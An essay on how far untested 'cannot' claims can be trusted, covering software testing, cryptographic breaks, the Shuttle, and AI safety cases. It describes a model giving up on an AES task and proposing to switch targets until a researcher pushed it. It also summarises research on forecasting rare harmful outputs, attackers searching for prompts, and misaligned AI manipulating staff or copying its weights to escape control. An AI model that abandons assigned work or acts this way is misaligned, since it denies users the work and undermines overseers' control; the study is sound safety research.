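(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Thirty tests without a failure give a bound of about 10 per cent, and 3,000 give 0.1 per cent. The true probability may be much lower, or zero. The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble actual use.

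For a machine that runs continuously, we count hours instead of tests. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once per billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without a failure. Two papers published in 1993 made this difficulty well known. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system must run without failure before an observer with no other information should give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours.

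| What the test has to do | Hours | Years with one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate below 10^-9 per hour with 95% confidence | 3 × 10^9 | 342,000 |
| Justify an even chance of another 10^9 hours without failure | 10^9 | 114,000 |
| Run until the first expected failure, at one per 10^9 ten-hour flights | 10^10 | 1.14 million |

Testing many units at once shortens the wait, but the last test in the table would still take 114 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli thought that such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely use more than ten.

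For their calculation, Littlewood and Strigini treated failures as random events at an unknown constant rate. If an observer starts with no view about that rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only one chance in a million of lasting another billion hours. Other ways of representing ignorance would change these figures, but not enough to matter.

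Fixing bugs during the test does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which the probability that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as testers removed bugs. A flight control system that processes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10^-15. If the trend continued, testers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but the last of these would take 340,000 years to appear. Progress slows because testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

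### Evidence other than testing

Engineers who need a very low failure rate can look for other evidence, such as redundancy, but they would have to show that the redundant versions do not fail together. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together at a rate of around 10^-10 per hour. If the true rate is 10^-7, a century of testing would still have a 92 per cent chance of revealing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli warn that people would be tempted to take such a result as proof of independence.

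A mathematical proof covers inputs that nobody has tested. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Checking the proof by computer makes mistakes much less likely, but it doesn't make the description more accurate. Claims based on physical law also rely on descriptions that may not match reality.

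Past success with the same development method is also some evidence. If the method has produced n systems and all of them met the requirement, an observer with no other information should expect the next to do so with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent, which is far from enough. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that an engineer can combine this evidence with a long clean test to make a stronger case than either would alone, but they did not think it would come close to 10^-9.

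In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the answers is correct, rather than whether the test is long enough. They also recommended using evidence of good engineering, such as careful design and proof, to judge how likely a program is to have no dangerous faults at all. This "probability of perfection" is useful for systems with long lives, because a program without faults will not fail however long it runs. But an engineer who is 99 per cent sure that a program is perfect still has to consider how it might behave if it is not.

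Another solution is to require less of the software. A reactor's shutdown system, for example, has to work only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers measure its probability of failure on demand. British guidance in the early 1990s was to assume that safety-critical software could never do better than 10^-4. By the rule of three, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. A separate safety mechanism can supply the rest of the protection. Requirements have still become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, had to achieve 10^-7, and by 2011 the proposed requirement for a newer design was 10^-9.

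In civil aviation, certifiers required good development practices for software rather than setting numerical targets. Littlewood and Strigini complained that certifiers were in effect demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. The safety record of airliners suggests that the practices work well, but most of that evidence came after the aircraft had begun carrying passengers.

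### The Space Shuttle

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was about one in a million by the managers' figure and 39 per cent by the engineers'.

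Officials had treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. There were 24 before Challenger, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the risk per flight. The true risk may have been close to that. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at various points in the program. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the result for the first flight was 1 in 12. At that risk, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about one in eight, so such a run would be lucky but not remarkable. Even the engineers' estimate was probably too optimistic for the early flights.

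Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the accidents exposed those causes. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before Challenger that included only the known risks would have put the risk at about a fifth of the true figure.

The successful flights had also produced warnings. On several of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, which the designers had not intended. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack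 at all. A tally of losses counts a flight with a damaged seal as a success, although the damage is evidence that the risk is higher than people thought.

### When somebody looks for the rare case

The estimates so far assume that nobody is trying to cause the failure. Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. If it receives ten random inputs a second, it will fail about once every three years on average, but someone who knows that input can make it fail immediately.

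An attacker who does not know the input has to find it. If guessing is the only way, that takes about a billion attempts, and the program's safety depends on how much time and computing power they require. If there is a quicker way, its safety depends on nobody finding it. Either way, the low-frequency claim becomes a claim of computational infeasibility or of no known method, and the frequency measured in ordinary use may have little bearing on either. For instance, ordinary users of the SpoC cipher might almost never send the empty message that exposes its flaw, but an attacker can send one on purpose.

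An attacker can also make independent failures coincide. Two pumps might fail together by accident only once in a million demands, but if both are in the same building, a saboteur who gets in to disable one can also disable the other.

Some events remain unlikely even when an attacker is trying to cause them. A thief who has three guesses at a randomly chosen four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, however clever the thief is. The thief cannot predict or influence the random choice, and the bank's limit on attempts prevents the thief from guessing until one PIN works.

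### Rare outputs of AI models

An AI model's output is usually partly random, so a model that almost always refuses a harmful request may occasionally comply. If it complies once in 1,000 attempts, a user who sends the same request 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Developers test models on far fewer queries than the public will send. If none of 1,000 test queries produces a harmful output, the rate on similar queries could still be as high as about 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean three million harmful outputs a day at a billion queries a day.

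In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few queries have much higher ones, so a larger set of queries will usually contain some that are more dangerous than any in the test.

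Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law,

−log Q(n) ≈ C n^(−c),

where C and c are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-8 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4. The exponent has halved for a tenfold increase in n. If it continues to halve, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^-2, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^-1. A developer could then predict that some users will easily get a harmful answer, although no test query had more than a small chance of producing one.

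The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method by having a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger samples. In most of these tests, "harmful output" meant one particular sentence or keyword, because calculating its probability takes little compute. They also compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the queries, after a suitable transformation, instead of focusing on the most dangerous ones.

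| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set danger level (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

Forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The typical error was still a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. But many of the misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

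In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, although a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in other situations.

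All these tests covered increases of at most about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, which would extend the line on their graph only slightly. But as Butler and Finelli warned about software, a model that is accurate for moderately rare failures may not be accurate for extremely rare ones, and the rarest are impractical to check.

The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who change their queries in response to the model's answers. Developers can imitate such attackers with an optimization program that searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues note that the search can miss dangerous prompts and can also find prompts too unusual to come up in practice. Such unusual prompts are false alarms for a claim about ordinary users, but an attacker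 can run the same search and use what it finds.

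## How each kind of claim weakens over time

Anyone who relies on a "cannot" claim needs to know how long it will last. A useful measure is the hazard rate, the chance per year that something overturns a claim that still stands. The crude models below show what drives this rate for each kind of claim.

### Physical law: errors present from the start

A sound argument from physical law does not weaken over time. If an argument from physical law has a false premise, the premise was usually false from the start, and time only gives people more chances to notice the error.

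The formula for failed searches applies here too, with errors in place of attacks. Suppose a new argument has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious premise error, and each independent review would find such an error half the time. Three clean reviews reduce the chance to about 0.13 per cent. Without review, the chance stays at 1 per cent no matter how much time passes.

Errors can go unnoticed for a long time, even in widely used work. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes for more than 30 years, although there are 46. They also describe a search routine in the standard library of the programming language Java, which programmers used for nine years before anyone found a bug in it. The bug appeared only with very long lists, so years of ordinary use did not test the faulty part.

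Time does matter if somebody alters the system, because the change may invalidate an argument that was correct when the designers made it. For example, a reactor's owner might connect a larger water tank. The argument therefore needs a new review after each modification, even if the last review was recent.

### Cost: a margin that shrinks

Suppose an attack costs 2^40 times what the attacker can spend, and the cost of computing halves every 18 months. The attack becomes affordable after 40 halvings, or 60 years. In general,

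years left = log2(margin) × halving time.

If somebody finds a method that saves a factor of 2^26, as Claude's attack did for HAWK-256, the margin falls to 2^14, which lasts 21 years. The discovery immediately removes 39 years of expected protection, and it may happen well before the method is published.

The halving time is uncertain. If the attacker's budget also doubles every three years, the margin of 2^40 shrinks by one bit a year and lasts 40 years instead of 60. Progress can also be uneven. The difficulty of academic factoring records doubled about every ten months between 1999 and 2009, but only about every four years in the following decade.

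Even so, users can follow prices and records and plan around them. If a secret has to stay safe for 20 years and replacing the cipher takes five, they should start replacing it while the margin still has at least 25 years left. This calculation fails only if someone finds a better method, which prices don't help users predict.

### No known method: a hazard that follows the search

Bernstein's count of the 2017 submissions gives a rough hazard rate. Of the 48 schemes that were still unbroken in January 2019, cryptanalysts had broken 12 by 1 November 2023, about 4.8 years later. If the hazard rate h was constant over that period, then

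e^(−4.8h) = 36/48, so h ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 per cent a year. Related schemes that fell together arguably count as one event. That leaves 8 breaks among 44 families and a rate of about 4 per cent. With so few events, anything from about 2 to 8 per cent would be consistent with the data.

These yearly rates depend on how much searching was done each year. If ten times as much searching produced ten times the hazard, h would rise to 0.6, and the chance of a break within a year would be 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 per cent.

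That condition may not hold. Extra searchers with the same training will often repeat one another's failures, as the long search for an attack on SIKE suggests. The number of breakable schemes may also be limited, in which case extra searchers would find the breaks sooner but would not find more of them.

Checking can also slow progress. Claude took a week to discover its improved attack on seven-round AES, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are. The number of announced breaks may therefore grow more slowly than the amount of searching. This delay offers little protection against a practical attack, which anyone can check by running it. The figure of 45 per cent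 shows how sensitive the forecast is to effort and is not a prediction.

Bernstein discusses two models that do not need one constant rate for all schemes. In the first, each scheme has a probability p(M) that somebody will publicly break it within M months. Data from 15 submissions to the AES competition suggest that p(12) is about 1/3. The 69 submissions of 2017 give about 30 per cent after 13 months and 48 per cent after 70. A scheme that has survived for M months then has a probability of

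(p(N) − p(M)) / (1 − p(M))

of falling by month N. The curve may level off below 100 per cent, because some schemes may have no weakness that anyone will ever find.

The second model, from Brown's *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks* (2021), assumes that every scheme is breakable and that the chance of having found the break approaches 100 per cent exponentially with time spent searching, at a rate specific to each scheme. Bernstein objects that any broken scheme confirms this model, but no unbroken scheme can count against it because people can always say it needs more searching.

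The objection is a good one against the model as a scientific hypothesis, but the model is more defensible as a precaution for someone who has to protect data. Brown's assumption and a p(M) that levels off can give nearly the same forecast over a few years, but their forecasts differ widely when the amount of searching rises enormously. If p(M) levels off at 60 per cent, four schemes in ten survive any amount of searching, whereas under Brown's assumption none do.

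### Low frequency: exposure and changing conditions

If an event has probability p on each occasion, the chance that it happens at least once in n independent occasions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The claim that a rare accident will never happen weakens as the number of flights grows. Suppose a certain failure destroys an aircraft once in a billion flight hours, and each aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its life. A fleet of 500 has a 3 per cent chance of ever losing one this way, and a fleet of 5,000 has a 26 per cent chance. The risk on any one flight is the same in both fleets.

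The other danger is that p changes. If poor maintenance makes the failure ten times as likely, the larger fleet's chance of at least one loss rises to 95 per cent. Airlines log their flight hours, so they can see n growing, but a change in p is hard to notice because a clean record is likely at either rate. After ten million hours, its chance is 99 per cent at the original rate and still 90 per cent at the higher one.

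### What happens when a claim fails

The four kinds also differ in how much warning people get and in how much damage a failure does.

| Kind of claim | Warning | Partial or total failure | Spread to similar claims | Cost for others to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Little, unless a reviewer finds the error | The proof of impossibility fails completely, though a new argument may still show that the risk is small | To systems with the same mistaken description | As much as recreating the physical conditions |
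| Cost | Often years, from prices and records | Partial: short keys fall first, and to the richest attackers | Cheaper hardware affects all ciphers, a better algorithm only some | About the same again for each key |
| No known method | Often none, sometimes near misses | Either | To schemes with the same structure | Often very little once the method is public |
| Low frequency | Near misses, if people record them | Usually one event at a time | Through shared causes | Nobody can repeat it at will without knowing the trigger |

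No-known-method claims vary most in how they weaken. In Bernstein's data, six of the 12 later breaks were attacks fast enough to run on ordinary computers. The other six were estimated to need between 2^70 and 2^97 operations, which is below the promised security but beyond most attackers. Two of those six, against the related schemes LEDAkem and LEDApkc, were also partial in how few keys they put at risk. For a version with much longer keys, an attack that takes as much computation as about 2^49 AES encryptions recovers only one key in 2^48, so a single attempt threatens almost no user's key.

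The computation needed to repeat a break determines who can use it. Factoring a second 896-bit number would take roughly another 30 GPU-years. By contrast, a published attack on the signature scheme Rainbow finds a secret key in 53 hours on average on a standard laptop, so an attacker needs no new idea and hardly any money to repeat it.

Attacks on weakened versions of a scheme can give some warning before the full version breaks. Each AI model that Fluri and colleagues tested broke between 24 and 61 scaled-down variants of schemes with no known practical attack, far more than it broke at full strength. Users have time to react when an attack works on gradually larger variants, but almost none when it needs hardly any more computation for larger keys, as with the attack on SIKE.

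### The weakest necessary premise

Most real claims depend on several premises, often of different kinds. If all of them are necessary, the claim is no more likely to last than its weakest premise, and it can easily be less likely. For example, five independent premises that each have a 90 per cent chance of holding until a given date have a 59 per cent chance of all holding until then.

Suppose that in December 2026 a hospital encrypts its archive with AES-256 (AES with 256-bit keys) and sends it to a backup site. It protects the AES key in transit with ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM. An eavesdropper copies everything. The claim "this encrypted archive cannot be read before 2050" then rests on at least six premises.

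| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| No ordinary computer can count through 2^256 AES keys | Physical law |
| The best known attack on ML-KEM-512 stays too expensive until 2050 | Cost |
| Nobody finds a much better attack on ML-KEM | No known method |
| Nobody finds a shortcut for AES-256 | No known method |
| Nobody finds a usable flaw in how the software encrypted the archive | No known method |
| The random number generator did not happen to malfunction and produce a guessable key | Low frequency |

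Theft of the keys, bribery and coercion are outside the threat model, so the claim does not cover them.

The physical-law premise is the most durable, since only an almost perfectly reversible computer or an enormous quantum computation could get round it.

The premise about how much computation an attack requires also looks safe for the 23 years the archive needs protection. The designers of Kyber-512, from which NIST developed ML-KEM-512, estimate that the best attack takes 2^151 gates. If the richest attacker can manage 2^100, the margin is 2^51, which would last about 76 years if it halved every 18 months. The designers' lowest estimate, 2^135 gates, would still give about 52 years.

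A better method could change this quickly. Claude's attack on HAWK-512 reduced the work required by a factor of 2^42. The attack is specific to HAWK, but if somebody found an equally large reduction for ML-KEM today, a margin of 2^9 would remain and the archive would become readable around 2040.

At 6 per cent a year, the chance of such a discovery over 23 years would be about 75 per cent. That rate is surely too high for ML-KEM, because it comes from schemes that had passed only about a year of public review, and lattice schemes like Kyber have since had much more. But even 1 per cent a year adds up to about 20 per cent by 2050, and nobody has the data to show that the true rate is lower.

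New ideas about lattice problems are still appearing. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal version of Claude. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM, and the other three support the security of lattice encryption. The new attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, so it leaves the archive safe.

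AES-256 is probably the stronger of the two ciphers. *some notes about anthropics new results* argues that designers deliberately make ciphers like AES messy and hard to untangle, so more intelligent work will not necessarily produce an attack. Public-key schemes such as RSA and ML-KEM depend on a handful of neatly structured mathematical problems, which too few people have studied.

The software premise may be even weaker. According to Anthropic, Claude found errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found any in the algorithms. If the hospital's software had such an error when it encrypted the data, a later update will not protect the copy the eavesdropper already has.

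The chance that the random number generator produces at least one guessable key grows with the number of archives. If one key in a million is guessable, the hospital's single archive has a one-in-a-million chance of having such a key. A storage company with a million archives has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one.

The hospital can add a second layer of encryption so that the data's security no longer depends on a given premise. Brown recommends combining different kinds of cryptography for highly sensitive data, because future attackers have more time to discover new attacks. Suppose the hospital protects the AES key with two unrelated public-key schemes, so that the eavesdropper has to break both. If each scheme has a 20 per cent risk of being broken and the risks are independent, the risk that both are broken is 4 per cent. Independence is doubtful because a searcher who becomes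 much better at attacking one scheme may also become better at attacking the other. But if the hospital combines the schemes correctly, the joint risk cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual risks.

### Long survival as evidence

A defender of the archive might reply that AES has gone unbroken since 2001, and that a cipher unbroken for 25 years is surely safer than one unbroken for five.

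Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives conditions under which this reasoning works. Suppose a scheme has a constant hazard rate k that we do not know, and that we consider every value between 0 and some maximum K equally likely. Averaging over those values, the probability that the scheme survives for t years is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which is close to 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. After t₀ years of survival, the chance of lasting another t is therefore about t₀/(t₀ + t), the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for software. A scheme that has lasted five years has an 18 per cent chance of lasting another 23. For one that has lasted 25 years, the chance is 52 per cent.

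According to Ord, each year a scheme goes unbroken teaches the observer that a high hazard rate is less likely, but the scheme itself does not grow stronger. The rate of breaks across a group of schemes also falls over time, because the weak ones tend to be broken early. The 2017 submissions fit this pattern, with 30 per cent broken in the first 13 months and about 6 per cent a year after that.

So the objection is right as long as the search is competent and reasonably steady. But age is not the only evidence. Cryptanalysts also know how the difficulty of attacking AES rises with each round, which justifies more than 52 per cent confidence.

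The reasoning holds only if the hazard does not rise too quickly. Ord shows mathematically that survival still predicts further survival if the hazard rises as a fixed power of time, but not if it rises exponentially. Human mortality rises exponentially late in life, which may be why a person of ninety cannot expect to outlive a person of twenty. If the chance of a break is proportional to search effort, and AI makes that effort grow exponentially, long survival would no longer predict further survival.

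One adjustment is to measure a scheme's age in units of search effort instead of years. If 25 years of human work on a cipher count as 25 units, and people and AI models together contribute ten units a year from now on, the next 23 years will bring 230 units. The cipher's chance of surviving them falls from 52 per cent to 25/255, or about 10 per cent. This shows how quickly a long record can lose its value, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that ten times the effort means ten times the hazard, and it still ignores everything except age.

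A new kind of searcher can search differently as well as add effort. HAWK's two years of expert review were evidence of what human specialists would find, but an AI model found an attack by combining well-known tools more thoroughly than they had. Anthropic reports a similar jump for LEA, a cipher for small devices that scrambles its input in 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version took 2^86 operations, while Claude's takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but the earlier 13-round record was a poor guide to what Claude could do.

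Trust in a long record of failed attempts can also discourage new attempts that would test the claim. In its first runs on AES, Claude reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find in the world's most-studied block cipher. A researcher told it that models assume such problems are impossible and do not try. After several more prompts and three days of work, Claude found the idea behind its faster attack on seven-round AES.

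## Which kind of claim an AI inability argument makes

When a developer says that an AI model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid, the evidence is usually that testers asked the model to do similar things and it failed. The testers searched for an ability in the model and did not find it, just as people search for a weakness in a cipher and do not find one.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes inability as one of four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. It compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like arguing that the robber is an infant. A control argument is like arguing that the robber is in jail, a trustworthiness argument that this robber does not steal, and a deference argument that the head of the security company vouches for the diamond's safety. The infant could not steal the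 diamond even if nobody guarded it. Likewise, an inability argument has to hold with every safeguard removed, for instance after the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

Nobody should test directly whether a model can help build a biological weapon, so testers use proxy tasks, such as answering questions about the subject. In the standard form of an inability argument, testers list ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. They then design proxy tasks that a model would need to be able to do to carry out those plans, and show that the model fails them even after training on examples of people doing them. The argument also requires that the model remain incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the testers be roughly as good at thinking up harmful plans as the people who might try them.

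### The cyber template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, developed this outline into the template for cyberattacks that the AI Security Institute has invited developers to apply. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until a test result can support each. Some steps divide a claim about a whole into claims about its parts, which requires a further premise that the list of parts is complete. Others replace a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as a test score in place of a skill, which requires a premise that the two are similar enough.

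The broad claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because they think that current tests cannot support one and that a number would suggest more rigour than exists. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, such as one in which a person without technical expertise attacks critical national infrastructure. In that case, the AI model must not raise the person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

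The developer only has to test the easiest risk models, on the assumption that a model that cannot enable simple attacks is unlikely to enable sophisticated ones. This is plausible for people, but the tasks that are hard for AI models are not always the ones that are hard for people. On ciphers with known weaknesses, Fluri and colleagues found that models failed more often at programming the attack than at analysing the cipher. A model might therefore fail an easy test because it lacks a routine skill, yet still contribute the difficult part of a harder attack.

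The next step is to choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a computer system to read a random string the tester has hidden there. Software can grade these automatically. One set of challenges covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Experiments are the best way to find out, although volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

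Testers then choose the settings for measuring performance. They can let the model work alone as an agent with tools, have a person supervise it and give hints, or ask people to solve the challenges while chatting with it. Results can differ between settings. For example, an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the same attacker would by asking the model questions.

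Finally, the developer reports that the model scored below the pass mark in every setting, and argues that the tests showed what it can do. How hard the testers must try to draw out the model's abilities depends on the attacker in the risk model. For the most sophisticated attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains become small. Ideally, they stop only when there are "no known approaches that will predictably yield large performance improvements".

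If all this holds, the developer can conclude that the model poses no unacceptable risk from conventional attacks. Novel attacks need a different argument, because nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if any appear, and be ready to take the model offline quickly. By their own definition, this is not an inability argument, because it relies on a safeguard. The safeguard also fails for a model whose weights are public, because the developer cannot take back the copies. They acknowledge that a developer who publishes the weights needs more foresight, but their template includes no test that would provide it.

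### Direct and indirect arguments

The cyber template is a direct argument, because testers have the model try something close to the harmful task. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) contrasts this with the indirect argument that the model lacks a skill the harmful task requires. The paper considers a model that persuades, deceives or blackmails its developer's employees to escape its restrictions. It suggests that such a model would need to understand its own situation, plan over many steps and work out what other people believe and want. A model that does badly on tests of these skills should therefore fail at manipulation too.

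Dassanayake and colleagues consider indirect arguments weaker because such arguments need the extra premise that every way of causing the harm requires the listed skills. Strength in one skill can also make up for weakness in another. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

Direct tests of manipulation are expensive, though, because a realistic one needs human participants. Dassanayake and colleagues give an example of a suitable standard, which is 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds in less than 0.1 per cent of attempts at each task. If the model never succeeds, the number of attempts n has to satisfy

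0.999^n ≤ 0.01, so n ≈ 4,600.

Testing ten tasks would take 46,000 attempts on human participants. Developers may well prefer to test the component skills, which a computer can grade.

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro is indirect. Its two main premises are that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm covertly, and that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. The argument therefore still holds if Gemini turns out to have one ability but not the other.

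*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that severe harm does not require such stealth. In two past incidents, a single bad change got past the ordinary controls. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

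The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is about a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. But the CrowdStrike case weakens the premise, because if an honest mistake can pass review and do billions of dollars of damage, a model might only need to make its sabotage look like one.

### Sorting the premises

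An inability argument combines premises of several kinds.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| There is no easier dangerous attack than those in the risk models | No known method | Somebody has thought of one, perhaps in secret |
| Every route to the harm needs the skills that the tests measure | No known method | Somebody finds a route that avoids them |
| The model cannot do the proxy tasks | No known method | Somebody finds a better prompt, tool or training set |
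| The attackers in question cannot pay for more elicitation | Cost | Computing gets cheaper, or the attackers are richer than the developer assumed |
| The model succeeds in under 1 per cent of attempts | Low frequency | Users make many attempts |
| The model will still fail at the end of its period of use | No known method | Users invent new ways of getting more out of it |

"The model cannot do the proxy tasks" is a no-known-method claim because particular people, using particular elicitation, looked for the ability and did not find it. Let s(e) be the model's score with elicitation method e. What the testers measure is the best score among the methods they tried, and

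best s(e) over the methods tried ≤ best s(e) over all methods.

The safety argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but testing provides only a lower one. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it, but showing that the model lacks the ability is harder. Cryptographers have the same problem when they try to establish how hard a cipher is to break.

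The premise about risk models also depends on what people know. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep methods of attack secret for national security, and suggest that developers consult governments. Without such help, a developer who says there is no easier attack may simply not know of one that exists, like the academics who did not know about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s and 1980s.

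A tester who stops because the gains have become small is assuming that an attacker would not pay for the small gains that remain. That assumption is reasonable for an amateur with a few hundred dollars, but much less so for a government, which might also have a private collection of software weaknesses on which to train the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough that some improvement after the test would not make the model dangerous.

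A low success rate may give little protection if attackers can check the results themselves. Suppose an agent breaks into a certain type of server in 1 per cent of attempts, and each attempt costs $5. An attacker can keep trying until one works, and needs no expertise to tell when it has. A success costs $500 on average, so the claim that the agent rarely succeeds amounts to a claim about how much a success costs.

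Manipulation is harder to repeat, because an employee who notices an attempt may report it. Even so, the safety case needs much more than a test that puts the success rate below 0.1 per cent. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of a developer whose target is at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model copies its own weights to an outside computer. A model that could succeed once in 1,000 attempts would meet that target only if it made no more than one attempt per thousand years.

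Almost nothing in these arguments depends on physical law. Models do have some strict limits. For example, a model whose weights fill one gigabyte cannot have memorised ten gigabytes of random data, because the weights have too few possible settings. But a person can learn to break into computers while memorising far less than that, and nobody has derived a comparable limit for the skills that worry developers.

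### Seven rounds of AES

Whether a model fails at a task may depend on how people ask it. Anthropic has published an unusually full record of how Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on seven-round AES after first giving up.

A researcher with no expertise in cryptography had built software that let Claude propose ideas and test them by experiment. The first runs covered versions of the cipher with five to seven of its ten rounds. Claude reported that there was "nothing easy to find", and that the researcher would have to choose another target to get a different result.

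When the researcher objected that models give up on such problems without trying, Claude rewrote the software's instructions to ask for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher then asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?" A few hours later Claude was still trying simple attacks, so the researcher told it to work like a top researcher and find new ones. The next morning it proposed switching to another cipher, and the researcher refused. The researcher's last message, sent that night, said the aim was hard findings, not easy ones, and none of these messages contained a cryptographic idea.

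Claude had the key idea three days later and spent a few more days refining the attack. By then it had produced a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which cost roughly $100,000.

Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* describes an attack that improves on one published by three cryptographers in 2013. The attacker first makes a huge table of the patterns that the middle four rounds can produce, then guesses enough of the key to undo the outer rounds and looks up the resulting pattern in the table. A match means the guess is probably right. The guess covers nine bytes of the key, and each byte multiplies the work by 256.

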